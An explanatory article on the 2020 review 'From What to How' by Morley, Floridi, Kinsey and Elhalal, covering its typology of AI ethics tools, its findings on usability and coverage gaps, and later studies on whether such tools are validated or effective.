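# "From What to How": the 2020 review by Morley, Floridi, Kinsey and Elhalal of tools for putting AI ethics principles into practice

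## What problem was the review written to address?

*From What to How* is a review article by Jessica Morley, Luciano Floridi, Libby Kinsey and Anat Elhalal about tools for putting AI ethics into practice. AI ethics principles are short published statements of what artificial intelligence should respect, such as fairness or privacy, and they usually have no legal force. By 2019 there were dozens of sets of principles. The four authors asked what a developer who agreed with the principles could use to follow them. A tool can be software, a checklist, a set of questions, a documentation template or an audit procedure.

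Morley and Floridi worked at the University of Oxford's Oxford Internet Institute, and Floridi also worked at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Kinsey and Elhalal worked at Digital Catapult, a British agency that helps companies adopt new digital technology and that, according to the preprint, paid for the research. The first preprint appeared in May 2019. The finished article went online on 11 December 2019 and appeared in the August 2020 issue of *Science and Engineering Ethics*, with the subtitle changed from "An Overview" to the more modest "An Initial Review". The review covers only machine learning, in which a system learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, though Morley and colleagues hoped the results would carry over to other branches of AI.

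### The wave of principles

The principles were a response to real problems. Early in the article, Morley and colleagues list six kinds of concern about algorithms, and some of their examples are concrete. US courts were using a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and researchers had found it no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Free apps in Google's store asked for much more personal data than paid ones. If a self-driving car killed someone, it could be unclear who was responsible.

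Organisations responded by publishing principles. Morley and colleagues report more than 70 documents in three years, a figure they take from two public lists, one kept by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Intel had all issued principles, as had a House of Lords committee, an expert group appointed by the European Commission, and the engineers' association IEEE.

In the widest comparison available at the time, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) of ETH Zurich gathered 84 documents setting out AI ethics principles, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had produced 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. No single principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five themes appeared in more than half: transparency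 (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

Jobin and colleagues also thought that groups were publishing so many principles because they wanted ethical guidance but also wanted to steer the debate towards their own priorities. Morley and colleagues repeat the point.

### The five principles

To sort tools by principle, Morley and colleagues needed one list of principles instead of 84. They used a set of five that Floridi had helped to devise. Floridi and Cowls explain its origin in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). They took six prominent documents, which contained 47 principles in total, and found that nearly all of them fitted under four headings that medical ethicists already used: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The rest concerned understanding AI systems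 and holding someone to account for them, so they added a fifth heading, explicability.

A bank that builds a model to score loan applicants can serve as an illustration of all five.

- **Beneficence** means doing good, for people and for the planet. The bank should be able to name a benefit, for instance that people without a credit history can now borrow.
- **Non-maleficence** means doing no harm, and in AI documents it mostly concerns privacy, security and misuse. A model can help borrowers and still leak their salaries, which is why this is a separate principle from beneficence.
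- **Autonomy** means that people keep the power to decide, including the power to decide what they hand over to a machine. Floridi and Cowls give the example of a pilot who can switch off the autopilot. At the bank it would be a loan officer who can overrule the score.
- **Justice** covers fairness and the sharing of benefits. The bank fails here if it turns down reliable borrowers from one part of town more often than equally reliable borrowers from another.
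- **Explicability** combines two questions: how does the system work, and who is responsible for the way it works? A refused applicant should be able to learn what counted against them, and somebody at the bank should have to answer for it.

In May 2019, while the project was under way, two new sets of principles came out within days of each other. On 22 May the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, announced that its 36 members and six other states had adopted a common standard on AI. Three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has the backing of the Chinese science ministry and the Beijing city government, released fifteen principles of its own. Morley and colleagues set both texts beside the five headings, using the part of the Beijing document that deals with research and development:

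| The five principles | OECD | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Do good |
| Non-maleficence | Robustness, security and safety | Be responsible; control risks |
| Autonomy | Human-centred values | For humanity |
| Justice | Fairness | Be diverse and inclusive; be ethical |
| Explicability | Transparency and explainability; accountability | Be ethical |

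The principles match well, and Morley and colleagues found it especially striking that the agreement now extended beyond Europe and the West. But matching them required splitting a single OECD principle, "human-centred values and fairness", across two rows and using Beijing's "be ethical" twice.

The five principles match the Zurich count less closely than the review suggests. Beneficence appeared in 41 of the 84 documents and freedom and autonomy in only 34, so two of the five headings fell short of a majority. Privacy did reach a majority, but it is placed under non-maleficence instead of having its own heading. The five principles are a reasonable way to arrange the material, though not the only one. The mismatch does limited damage to the review, because the principles serve mainly as labels for sorting tools.

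### A fragile consensus

Morley and colleagues welcome the agreement but call it "fragile". Part of the problem was that the same word could mean different things. Transparency was the most common theme, but Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what should be disclosed. In some it was source code, and in others it was the system's limits, who was responsible for it or how much money had gone into it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from companies. Two firms could both promise transparency, publish completely different things and each claim to have kept the promise.

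The other weakness was that almost none of the principles were binding. The OECD standard is a recommendation, and the European Commission's guidelines were also voluntary, although they later influenced law. When Cole, Cant and colleagues consulted AlgorithmWatch's inventory three years later for *Politics by Automatic Means?* (2022), it had grown to 173 sets of principles, but AlgorithmWatch classed only 8 as binding agreements.

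Morley and colleagues thought a shared list of principles was still useful because it gave people a common vocabulary for stating what they expected of an AI system and a benchmark for judging the result, but they did not think it had changed how anyone designed these systems.

### Why agreement did not help developers

Suppose a developer at a bank reads that the loan model must be fair. That could mean approving the same share of men and women, or making mistakes about men and women equally often. It may be impossible to do both, and the word "fair" doesn't specify which matters more, so the developer can fully agree with the principle and still not know what code to write.

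Jobin and colleagues found that only 3 of the 84 AI ethics documents they reviewed specifically addressed developers or designers outside the issuing organisation. Another 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff, who would include some developers, but the documents most often addressed several groups at once.

Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, examined the contents of AI ethics guidelines. Morley and colleagues relied on an early version of his study, which covered 21 guidelines; the published version, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), covers 22. Almost all of the guidelines' authors suggested that technical solutions existed for many of the problems they described, but only two of the guidelines contained any technical explanation, and very little of it. This is odd, because computer scientists had already done a great deal of work on the most common themes,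 which were accountability, privacy and fairness. Several large technology companies were already offering software for finding and reducing bias. A developer would not have learned much about this technical help from the guidelines. Hagendorff concludes that ethicists need to work in much finer detail, which he calls "microethics", and examine matters such as how people select training data.

Hagendorff also asks whether guidelines influence decisions in AI at all, and answers, "No, most often not." His most direct evidence in the preprint is a 2018 experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from working life, such as what to do about collecting user data. Some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and others did not. The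 two groups' answers did not differ statistically significantly on any dilemma.

That result is useful, but Hagendorff relies on it rather heavily when he puts the effectiveness of such codes at "almost zero". The participants answered a survey about imagined situations, without colleagues or deadlines, and the code was a general one for computing, not a set of AI principles. Failing to detect a difference among 168 people also doesn't show that there is none. The experiment still casts doubt on the idea that showing people a page of principles is enough.

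### What technology workers wanted

Morley and colleagues cite a survey by Doteveryone, a British think tank that campaigned for responsible technology, as evidence that developers themselves felt the lack of practical help. They report that 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources to help with ethical considerations. The survey report, *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019), gives 78% for the share who would like "practical methods, workshops and resources", a difference too small to affect the argument. The 79% figure appears in the report for other questions, one of which asked whether it is important to consider the consequences of a new technology for people and society.

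The sample matters more, because it covered technology workers in general. In February and March 2019, the polling company Ipsos MORI questioned 1,010 of them in the UK, including product managers, user researchers and designers as well as engineers and data scientists. According to the technical note to Ipsos' *Technology Professionals Survey*, they came from an online panel, and the mix of job roles "fell out naturally", meaning Ipsos did not adjust it to match the industry. The question was about technology and its consequences for society, and did not mention AI principles. Respondents could also say yes to more resources without giving anything up. The survey is decent evidence that British tech workers want help, but only indirect evidence about the people who build machine learning systems.

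Survey respondents said they relied mostly on their own moral compass, conversations with colleagues and internet searches to judge the possible effects of their work. Among those who worked in AI, 81% wanted more opportunity to assess such effects, compared with 63% of the whole sample.

Another finding fits the review's programme less well. Respondents to Miller and Coldicutt's survey most often chose government regulation as the most effective way to make the industry live up to its responsibilities, and only 2% chose a voluntary commitment. The AI workers put company policy first. Wanting better tools is compatible with wanting regulation, but the review does not report that the workers surveyed asked for both.

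### Shopping, bluewashing and shirking

Morley and colleagues used three terms from Floridi's work to describe what they worried organisations might do while principles stayed vague and practical guidance scarce.

*Ethics shopping* means choosing principles that fit what one already does instead of changing one's behavior. If the bank never explains its refusals and doesn't want to start, its managers can look through the published lists and adopt one that covers security and fairness but not explanation.

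*Ethics bluewashing* is Floridi's term for what others call ethics washing, by analogy with the greenwashing of polluting products. An organisation makes misleading claims or takes superficial measures to look more ethical than it is. For example, the bank might announce an ethics board with well-known members, then let it meet only once a year and give it no power to stop a product.

*Ethics shirking* means doing less work on ethics wherever that work mistakenly seems less rewarding. A company might test its hiring software carefully for bias in a country where journalists and regulators pay attention, but skip the tests on the version it sells in a poorer country where it expects no one to complain.

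Morley and colleagues expected the growing consensus to make ethics shopping harder, since a firm that picks odd principles stands out once others have settled on the same five. They argued that bluewashing and shirking would remain risks as long as practical guidance was missing. This is plausible for a company that means well but does not know how to proceed. It is less convincing for a deliberate bluewasher, who can fill in a checklist for show as easily as publish a principle. The review does not measure how common any of the three practices is, so its warning is about what could happen.

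Morley and her co-authors wrote that if nobody closed the gap between principles and practice, the harm from ethical mistakes might come to outweigh the benefits of AI, and a single scandal could be enough to stifle innovation. The public might stop accepting algorithmic systems, fewer organisations would adopt them, and society would lose the good they could have done. Practical ethics was therefore partly a way to protect AI's benefits, and they called for a "second phase" of AI ethics that would translate the "what" into the "how". To contribute to this, they found the tools that already existed and sorted them in a grid by ethical principle and stage of development.

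## How did the authors look for tools, and what did they find?

Morley and her co-authors searched the literature for tools instead of interviewing developers, because they suspected that tools existed but had not made it out of academic papers and early prototypes. Ville Vakkuri and colleagues had recently interviewed developers at five companies that build AI systems in different fields. According to Morley and her co-authors, those developers knew that ethics might matter to their work, but their companies seemed to give them no tools or methods for dealing with it.

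### The search

They searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed research; arXiv, a server where scientists post papers, often before peer review; PhilPapers, an index of philosophy; and Google. In Scopus, arXiv and Google, they paired fifteen terms, such as "privacy", "bias" and "impact assessment", with "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". In PhilPapers, they looked through eleven categories instead, such as "harm in applied ethics". They ran the first searches in February 2019 and then checked weekly alerts until mid-July.

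The searches returned over 1,000 results. The authors kept 425 sources that they judged relevant, usable by machine learning developers and applicable across industries. The May preprint had 253, and some of the sources added later had little to do with tools. Morley and colleagues explain in a footnote that the 425 include works on discourse ethics, a philosophical theory they took up at a peer reviewer's suggestion. Other sources were also theoretical, so the number of tools is much smaller than 425. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) put the number of methods and tools in the finished grid at 106 in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, where they used the grid as the starting point for their own tool.

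The authors left out tools made for a single industry, such as a checklist for hospitals. They say they certainly missed many public tools and very likely missed private ones, such as the toolkit developed by the consulting firm PwC. The search favoured general-purpose academic work, so the results probably overrepresent tools that are hard to use. A tool for one industry can use that industry's vocabulary and rules, and a consultancy has a commercial reason to make its tools work for clients.

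### The grid

The authors call their 35-cell grid a typology. Its five rows are the ethical principles, and its seven columns are stages of development, which they took from an auditing framework by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

A principle such as autonomy is too vague to sort tools by, so the authors first broke each principle down into requirements. They borrowed this approach from the European Commission's expert group, whose April 2019 guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Morley and colleagues listed 23. Under beneficence, for example, developers should have a clear purpose for building a system and consult the people it will affect. Non-maleficence covers seven requirements, including security, accuracy and privacy. The two under autonomy are that users should be able to make informed decisions and that humans should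 oversee the system.

The authors placed each tool by which requirement it met and at what stage somebody could use it. *A Typology of AI Ethics Tools, Methods and Research*, a shorter version that Morley, Floridi and colleagues wrote for a 2019 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, lists the data statement, for example, under justice at the training data stage. Researchers fill in this form when they put together a collection of text, to help reduce exclusion and bias. Audit studies, in which researchers test a live website for discrimination, are under justice at the monitoring stage.

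One of the journal's peer reviewers objected that the sorting looked ad hoc, asking why the protection of fundamental rights belonged under beneficence and not justice, and why privacy did not count as a fundamental right. The authors agreed that these were open questions, but replied that answering them was outside the paper's scope. They only wanted to see whether developers had the tools to meet the requirements of the Commission's framework as it stood.

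The reply is only partly satisfying. The Commission's guidelines had four principles, which did not include beneficence, so the authors decided for themselves what to put under it. Such decisions can change how full a row looks. For instance, they put auditability under justice, but an audit tool could just as well have gone under explicability, which includes accountability.

The authors also did not want anyone to treat the grid as a to-do list with one task per cell. They wanted tools to work like a speed camera, which leaves drivers free to speed in an emergency and pay the fine, rather than a speed bump, which slows every driver, even one in an ambulance. Like the camera, a tool should make developers face a choice and think about their reasons. One example is the dataset nutrition label, a standard summary of what a dataset contains, which gives a team something specific to argue about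 before it uses the data.

### One row, from start to finish

The published article prints one row of the grid in full, for non-maleficence:

| Stage | What happens | Example tool |
|---|---|---|
| Business and use-case development | Somebody proposes using AI for a problem | Seven principles of "privacy by design" |
| Design | The team turns the proposal into requirements for engineers | A step-by-step privacy impact assessment |
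| Training and test data | The team obtains its first data | DataMin, code that cuts input data down to what the program needs |
| Building | Engineers build the application | A tutorial on training models to resist attacks |
| Testing | The team tests the system | A method for verifying that an autonomous agent never knowingly makes an unsafe choice |
| Deployment | The system goes live | Questions to ask about automated systems in public services |
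| Monitoring | The team assesses how the system performs | A privacy audit procedure |

At the bank that wants to score loan applicants, the team would follow the seven principles by planning for privacy before anyone writes code and making it the default. They would use the impact assessment to work out what could go wrong with people's salary data. DataMin would then filter each applicant's record before it reaches the model, removing marital status if the score does not depend on it.

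The tutorial covers adversarial training, which addresses a different threat. An attacker can often make a model give a wrong answer by slightly changing its input. Engineers can generate such inputs themselves and train the model to answer them correctly, which makes such attacks less likely to succeed. Once the system is running, the privacy audit checks, for example, whether the bank has stated a purpose for the data and collects only what it needs.

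This works fairly well so far, but the bank's developer would get stuck at the two remaining stages. The verification method is for autonomous agents, which choose actions based on their beliefs about a situation, whereas a loan model only produces a score. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, wrote the deployment questions for policy and legal advocates who deal with public services. Four of the seven tools also concern privacy, which is only one of the seven requirements under non-maleficence. In the preprint, Morley and colleagues add that all the techniques in this row were still in the academic research phase. They picked this row because it has something at every stage, but its tools still would not take a developer through all of them.

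### Too many tools for explaining models

The authors found that tools were spread unevenly over the grid. Almost all the tools for beneficence were meant for the planning stages, and in May the authors had found none for deployment. They had also found very few that supported autonomy during building and testing. Explicability at the testing stage had the most tools, mostly statistical methods for explaining a model's output after the fact.

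LIME and SHAP are the best-known examples. LIME explains a single prediction by making many slightly altered copies of the input, recording how the model's output changes, and fitting a simple formula to those changes. SHAP takes the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the input features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

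At the bank, either method might show that a low income took 12 points off an applicant's score and a recent change of address took off another 5. An engineer can use this to check that the model relies on sensible information, but the applicant still doesn't know whether her address should count at all, what the bank has inferred about her from it or how to contest the result. Morley and colleagues conclude that such tools are at best necessary but not sufficient, because they give people no more control over what others infer from their data. They argue that outsiders also need to know what a system was for and why its makers designed it that way, which they can't learn from a statistical analysis of the finished model.

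Morley and colleagues give two reasons why researchers built so many of these tools. Explaining a model looks like a problem that mathematics can solve, so it attracts people who like technical solutions. Explicability also seems to help with the other four principles, since people can more easily check whether a system is fair or safe if they can see how it works. In the preprint, they had attributed the number of tools largely to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, with its large fines and its supposed right to an explanation. The published article omits that argument from its discussion of explicability. These reasons are all plausible, but the authors didn't test any of them.

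The article doesn't give the number of tools in each cell, so it is hard to tell how unevenly they were spread. The preprint has a map of the grid that shades each cell by its number of tools, in bands from zero to more than 16. The workshop paper has no counts either, and its poster has only a colour map. If Hladikova and colleagues are right about the total of 106, the average is only about three tools per cell, so adding a handful of missed papers could bring a nearly empty cell up to the average.

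A bigger problem is that Morley and colleagues deliberately left out most research on fairness in machine learning. They explain in a footnote that much of it concerns definitions and statistics, while the grid is for tools that help people discuss design decisions, and that a decade of research would not fit into one row of a table. The field is certainly large. Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020) reports more than 21 mathematical approaches to fairness. But the grid includes the explanation methods LIME and SHAP, which are statistical too. Leaving out fairness research while counting explanation methods makes explicability look more dominant than it was. There probably were many explanation tools, but the grid is poor evidence that there were few tools for justice.

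### Few tools for what happens after launch

Morley and colleagues found few tools that gave developers a meaningful way to assess a system's effects on individuals, and even fewer that dealt with its effects on society. Their main evidence is that the deployment column was very sparsely filled. They think this is because human behaviour is complicated and difficult to turn into design tools that are simple and work everywhere.

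Morley and her co-authors note that developers tended to assume a prediction is the same as a decision, and that machine learning researchers had done little work on how people get from one to the other. For example, a loan officer who sees a low score might overrule it, follow it blindly or ask the applicant for more documents. The design of the screen could affect which of these happens, but there were hardly any tools to help developers leave the officer with real options.

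The authors worried that companies would fill the gap with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. Their example is a mortgage lender that turns down an applicant because of her gender. To add some invented numbers, suppose the lender approves men who earn £30,000 but women only if they earn £40,000. It refuses a woman who earns £35,000 and tells her, truthfully, that she would have got the mortgage with another £5,000 a year. She would also have got it as a man, but the lender can choose which explanation to give and will naturally choose the one that sounds harmless.

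This is a good argument against letting lenders pick the explanation. It is a weaker argument against the technique, because an auditor could use it to expose the discrimination by changing only the applicant's gender and running the model again.

The sparse deployment column also makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because monitoring, which comes after deployment, has its own column. The audit studies that the authors placed in the monitoring column can show whether a live system treats people unfairly. But these audits look for a harm that someone already suspects, and they would not tell a bank what its lending model does to a neighbourhood over ten years.

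### Hard to use

The authors judged the "vast majority" of the tools not actionable, because they offered little help on how to use them in practice. Even where researchers had released their code, the documentation was often thin and users needed a lot of skill. The tools for the early stages included a guide to human-centred design and advice on consulting the public from the charity Involve and the AI company DeepMind. These can help a team find out what people value, but in the preprint Morley and colleagues complain that such methods give little guidance on what to do when groups value different things. If a team has no way to handle those differences, the loudest groups are likely to get their way.

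Poor usability can also perpetuate itself. If nobody tries the tools in real projects, nobody can measure what they achieve. Without results, there is no business case for spending money on them, so they remain prototypes. The authors admit they don't know whether the tools would make AI systems easier to govern.

The authors based their judgement that the tools are hard to use on reading about them. They report no trial of the tools with developers, no scoring system for usability and no number behind "vast majority". They had also screened their sources for whether developers could act on them, so "actionable" must have meant something weaker in the screening than in their conclusion.

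For their verdict that the tools are hard to use, Morley and colleagues cite an interview study by Vakkuri and colleagues, in which five companies seemed to give their developers no ethics tools. Developers who have never received a tool cannot say whether it is hard to use, so the study suggests only that the tools were not reaching them. Five companies is also a very small sample.

The authors were in a good position to run a trial. Their funder, Digital Catapult, supported machine learning start-ups, and Floridi chaired its ethics committee. By April 2020, more than 35 companies had gone through one of Digital Catapult's ethics consultations. It also promoted an online hub where companies could find suitable tools. But on the poster for the NeurIPS workshop, Morley and colleagues wrote that practitioners could not consult the typology and find the tools they needed.

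The verdict is an expert opinion about the tools, and the article does not measure how well developers can use them. It may still be right, because a careful reader can see when a paper has no instructions, and missing documentation is an obstacle to using a tool.

### Too strict, too flexible or too unpredictable

The authors add a more philosophical complaint, which they take from Marcus Arvan. In a 2018 article, Arvan described a "moral-semantic trilemma" for anyone who tries to program a machine to behave ethically. The bank's loan model can illustrate all three ways to fail:

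- **Too strict.** The programmers tell the model to approve exactly the same share of men and women. It does so even in a month when most of the men who apply are bankrupt.
- **Too flexible.** They tell it to "be fair", and everyone involved reads into the word whatever suits them.
- **Too unpredictable.** They let it work out what is fair from examples of human judgement, and nobody can be sure what it will do with an unusual applicant.

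Morley and colleagues claim in a single sentence that almost all the tools in their grid fail in one of these ways, and they don't say which tools have which fault. The trilemma also fits some tools better than others. It applies well to a fairness rule in a program, because a computer will follow the rule even when the result makes no sense. People using a checklist can notice when a rule doesn't suit the case in front of them, so the more likely fault in checklists and discussion guides is vagueness.

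The authors recommend bringing in people from other fields. They suggest that developers are used to problems where they can measure how an input relates to an output, while philosophers, lawyers and social scientists are used to debating what words like "fairness" mean. They also want teams to keep checking whether a system still follows its original principles, because a principle in the business plan can disappear from the code before launch.

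### Six recommendations and the cost of going first

Morley and colleagues thought that researchers were building whatever tools interested them and leaving the gaps unfilled. They asked the machine learning community to work together on six things:

1. a common language;
2. tools that give people, as individuals, groups and societies, an equal and meaningful chance to take part in design at every stage;
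3. an evaluation of the existing tools, to find out what works and what needs improvement;
4. openness, reproducible results and the sharing of knowledge and software;
5. worked examples that follow one principle through all the stages of development;
6. business models and incentives that balance the costs and rewards of ethical AI across society.

The common language and the worked examples were new in the published article. The evaluation is surely the most urgent item, because without it nobody can tell which of the 106 tools to document better and which to drop.

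Every exercise in the grid takes time, and so does developing new tools to fill the gaps. Morley and colleagues argue that a company that does all this may put itself at a financial disadvantage, so they call for new incentives and a longer-term view across the whole sector. If the bank spends three months consulting borrowers and checking its loan model, a rival can skip that work and win the customers, who cannot see the difference. No bank wants to go first, though each might be willing to do the work if the others did it too.

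They give no example of a company that lost business this way, and a bank that skips the checks may later face lawsuits and bad publicity. If they are right about the incentives, though, better tools can solve only part of the problem. Clear instructions might cut the bank's three months to one, but the rival that skips the work would still launch first.

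## Have the tools improved, and do they work?

Better tools only help if people want to use them. Morley, Floridi, Kinsey and Elhalal later admitted they had assumed in the review that all practitioners, meaning the people who design, build and deploy AI systems, knew about the ethical side of their work, thought it important and were looking for ways to deal with it. They worked with two colleagues to test this assumption.

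### Do practitioners want to act?

For *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021), Morley, Kinsey and colleagues shared a survey link through social media and mailing lists and received 54 responses. They also interviewed six people in the UK from start-ups, big technology companies and the public sector.

In the survey, 91% of respondents said it was very important to design AI products ethically. But when asked which principles their company claimed to follow, 41% named privacy and security and only 7% named autonomy. Morley and colleagues conclude that for many practitioners ethics means complying with data protection law. That may be right, but what a company claims is a poor guide to what its employees understand.

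The survey also compared the kinds of help people had used with those they would find useful. While 13% had used ethical design specifications, 28% said they would find them useful. For codes of conduct the gap was smaller, at 20% and 24%. Only 6% had used external ethics audits. The researchers read this as unmet demand, especially for practical resources. But 28% is also rather low, given that most respondents thought ethics very important. The Doteveryone survey had found much wider demand, but its question covered practical help in general.

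A sample this small can show very little. The gap between 13% and 28% is eight people, and three people make up the 6% who had used audits. Even with a random sample of 54, the 28% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This sample was not random, because respondents passed the link on to others, and people who answer a survey about AI ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The published breakdown by employer adds up to 40, not 54. The researchers warn that some participants may not have understood the questions and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

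On obstacles, one interviewee said people wanted to do the right thing, but "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". The review had this kind of developer in mind. But fewer than two-thirds of the survey respondents felt confident that they would know whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think about ethics. A better checklist can help developers see what to look for, but they would still need a manager who listens. In this small study, the assumption looks half right, because the people who answered did want to act but lacked more than tools.

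### Whom are the tools for?

In *Putting AI ethics to work* (2021), Ayling and Chapman collected 169 documents on AI ethics and found that 39 offered a practical tool. They sorted the tools by the review's seven stages of development and added an eighth, for buying a system from another company. They noted who would apply each tool and who would receive the results.

Developers, quality assurance staff and product managers would apply most of the tools, and senior managers would receive the results. Users and the wider public had almost no role. Nearly all the tools were for self-assessment, and only five involved anyone outside the organisation.

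The lead researcher had trained as an environmental auditor, so the pair compared AI ethics tools with older practices such as environmental impact assessment. People assessing a dam's impact commonly measure the state of the river first, and the public usually gets a say. Of the 39 AI tools, 16 were impact assessments, and all 16 used a checklist or questionnaire. Only one included a baseline study, and none included a way of measuring change. If the bank with the loan model didn't record how often it turned down reliable borrowers before adopting an ethics tool, it can't find out whether the tool helped them.

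Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined whom toolmakers expect to do the ethical work. They chose 27 varied toolkits that showed some sign of real use. Technology companies helped make 16 of them. Even when the makers described fairness as a social problem as well as a technical one, they mostly expected individual data scientists and engineers to do the work.

Many of the toolkits advise teams to involve the people a system will affect, but give little guidance on how to find these people or what to do with their views. Microsoft's Community Jury, for example, brings members of the public together to discuss a planned technology. The instructions recommend hiring a "neutral" user researcher but don't explain what would make someone neutral. Another toolkit calls for "power-aware" engagement with communities but gives no method for it. A rare exception is the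 Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which gives residents a list of questions to put to officials and technology vendors.

Wong and colleagues found even less on office politics. A typical toolkit would let the bank's data scientist measure whether the loan model treats one part of town unfairly, but it includes no advice on what to do if her manager wants to launch the model anyway.

The 27 toolkits are not a representative sample, and in both studies, as in the review, the researchers read the tools but did not watch anyone use them. Still, three teams with different questions all found that toolmakers leave the hard parts to the user.

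### Easy to use or effective?

The review mainly criticized the tools' usability, which is how easily the intended users can apply them. Usability is separate from effectiveness, which is whether using a tool causes the change it is meant to bring about. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) based *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* on this distinction and illustrate it with a template for documenting datasets.

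Such a template is a form on which a team records where its data came from, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. To test usability, researchers could ask ten data scientists at the bank to fill in the form for a file of past loans. If the data scientists understand the questions and finish within an hour, the form is usable.

But the point of the form is to prevent misuse of data. Suppose the file covers only people whose applications the bank approved. A model trained on it gets no information about how the refused applicants would have repaid. The form works if a team reads about this gap and looks for better data as a result. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often teams with the form and similar teams without it train models on unsuitable data. A tedious form might pass this test, but even one that takes ten minutes to complete will fail if nobody opens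 it again.

Berman and colleagues, who have developed such tools themselves, read 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Most evaluations concerned usability, and only four publications directly discussed effectiveness. In two of those four, researchers tried out workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops, and wrote of "initial effectiveness".

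In many of the tests, one person worked alone with a tool on a public dataset, such as US census data from 1994. These tests show whether an individual can operate the software, but they leave out colleagues, deadlines and the need for a manager to approve extra hours. In one evaluation, almost half of the participants could not correctly interpret what a model did from the tool alone.

Making a tool easier to use can also make it less effective. Toolmakers often try to fit a tool smoothly into a developer's routine, but the tool is needed because that routine does not produce fair or transparent systems, so some disruption may be necessary. One publication in the sample warns that automating a tool could save its users time but leave them with a poorer understanding, because they explore less.

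Even if toolmakers fixed every problem described in the review, with clear instructions and good documentation, that wouldn't show that the tools improve AI systems. Berman and colleagues chose their 27 tools for variety and could only include published evaluations. Companies may have results they haven't published, but developers choosing a tool can't see those either.

### 226 tools, 82 with any validation

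The largest study of the tools, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), comes from Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers found 1,313 papers through Google Scholar and Scopus and added the tools from five earlier reviews, including *From What to How*. After screening, they had 226 tools. For each one, they recorded which stages of development and whose responsibilities it addressed, and whether its makers mentioned any check of its usability or effectiveness.

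They set a very low standard for such a check. A pilot in a real organisation counted, but so did testing the code or working through a made-up case. Even so, only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) met the standard. The other 144 did not, although the article gives that number as 151.

"Not validated" here means only that the tool's own documentation mentions no validation. Other researchers may have tested the tool later. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that busy organisations won't look for such studies, which is plausible, but they did not test this suspicion. They also point out that experts built some of the unvalidated tools in consultation with the people concerned, so these tools are not necessarily bad.

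Conversely, a validated tool is not necessarily good. Model cards are short standard summaries of what an AI model is for and how well it performs. They count as validated because their makers worked through two hypothetical cases. Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research that found the cards' emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms, including ones that matter more to affected communities, who were among the cards' intended users.

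The 82 validated tools were spread over the stages of development like this:

| Stage that the tool addresses | Share of validated tools |
|---|---|
| Value proposition: is the system worth building? | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% |
| Testing | 47.6% |
| Validation | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 26.8% |

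Many tools covered several stages, so the shares add up to more than 100%. But only three of the 82 covered both the initial case for a system and its later monitoring. Two of the three covered all nine stages: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist.

The split by role was more uneven. Of the validated tools, 78.0% dealt with developers' work, 18.3% with organisational leaders, 11.0% with end-users and 9.8% with affected communities. Only one validated tool, the Community Jury, involved affected communities in deciding whether a system was worth building.

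The study supports the review's findings that tools cover development unevenly and that hardly anyone has shown what they achieve. Unlike the review, it counts how many tools have been validated, but it doesn't measure how easily developers can use them. Its support is not fully independent, because the tools it examined included those from the review.

Kuehnert and colleagues seem to contradict Ayling and Chapman, who found many tools for the first two stages. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Ayling and Chapman sorted tools by when somebody uses them, whereas Kuehnert and colleagues sorted them by the stage whose problems they address. For example, a user might read a model card after launch, but the card is about statistical modelling. Both studies found few tools for monitoring, so that gap doesn't seem to depend on the sorting method.

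The review's third finding, that tools for explicability outnumber all others, remains untested. Kuehnert and colleagues did not sort tools by ethical principle, and they left out tools they considered too narrow, including those for a single explanation method. LIME and SHAP, the review's best-known examples, are tools of this kind.

The study also cannot show whether tools have improved since 2019, because it pools old and new tools and nobody counted validated tools in the same way at the time of the review. There are certainly more tools now, but that would not be much of an improvement if they had the same gaps.

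### Keeping up with newer AI

The OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI listed 939 entries on 31 July 2025, according to *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), a report from the British research programme RAi UK. The OECD does not assess whether the tools are effective, and RAi UK found little evidence that any of them are widely used.

Tools also go out of date. A team funded by RAi UK built a toolkit to help small companies in Britain and the EU meet transparency requirements. A company specifies whom it wants to be transparent to and why, and the toolkit recommends actions. In RAi UK's *transparency regulation toolkits for responsible artificial intelligence*, one organisation that tried it reports that it "structures the issues surrounding transparency very well". But the law and the technology kept changing, and the team lacked the capacity to keep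 updating the toolkit. The team now wants to build an interactive AI version and test it with 20 to 30 small companies, if it can find the money.

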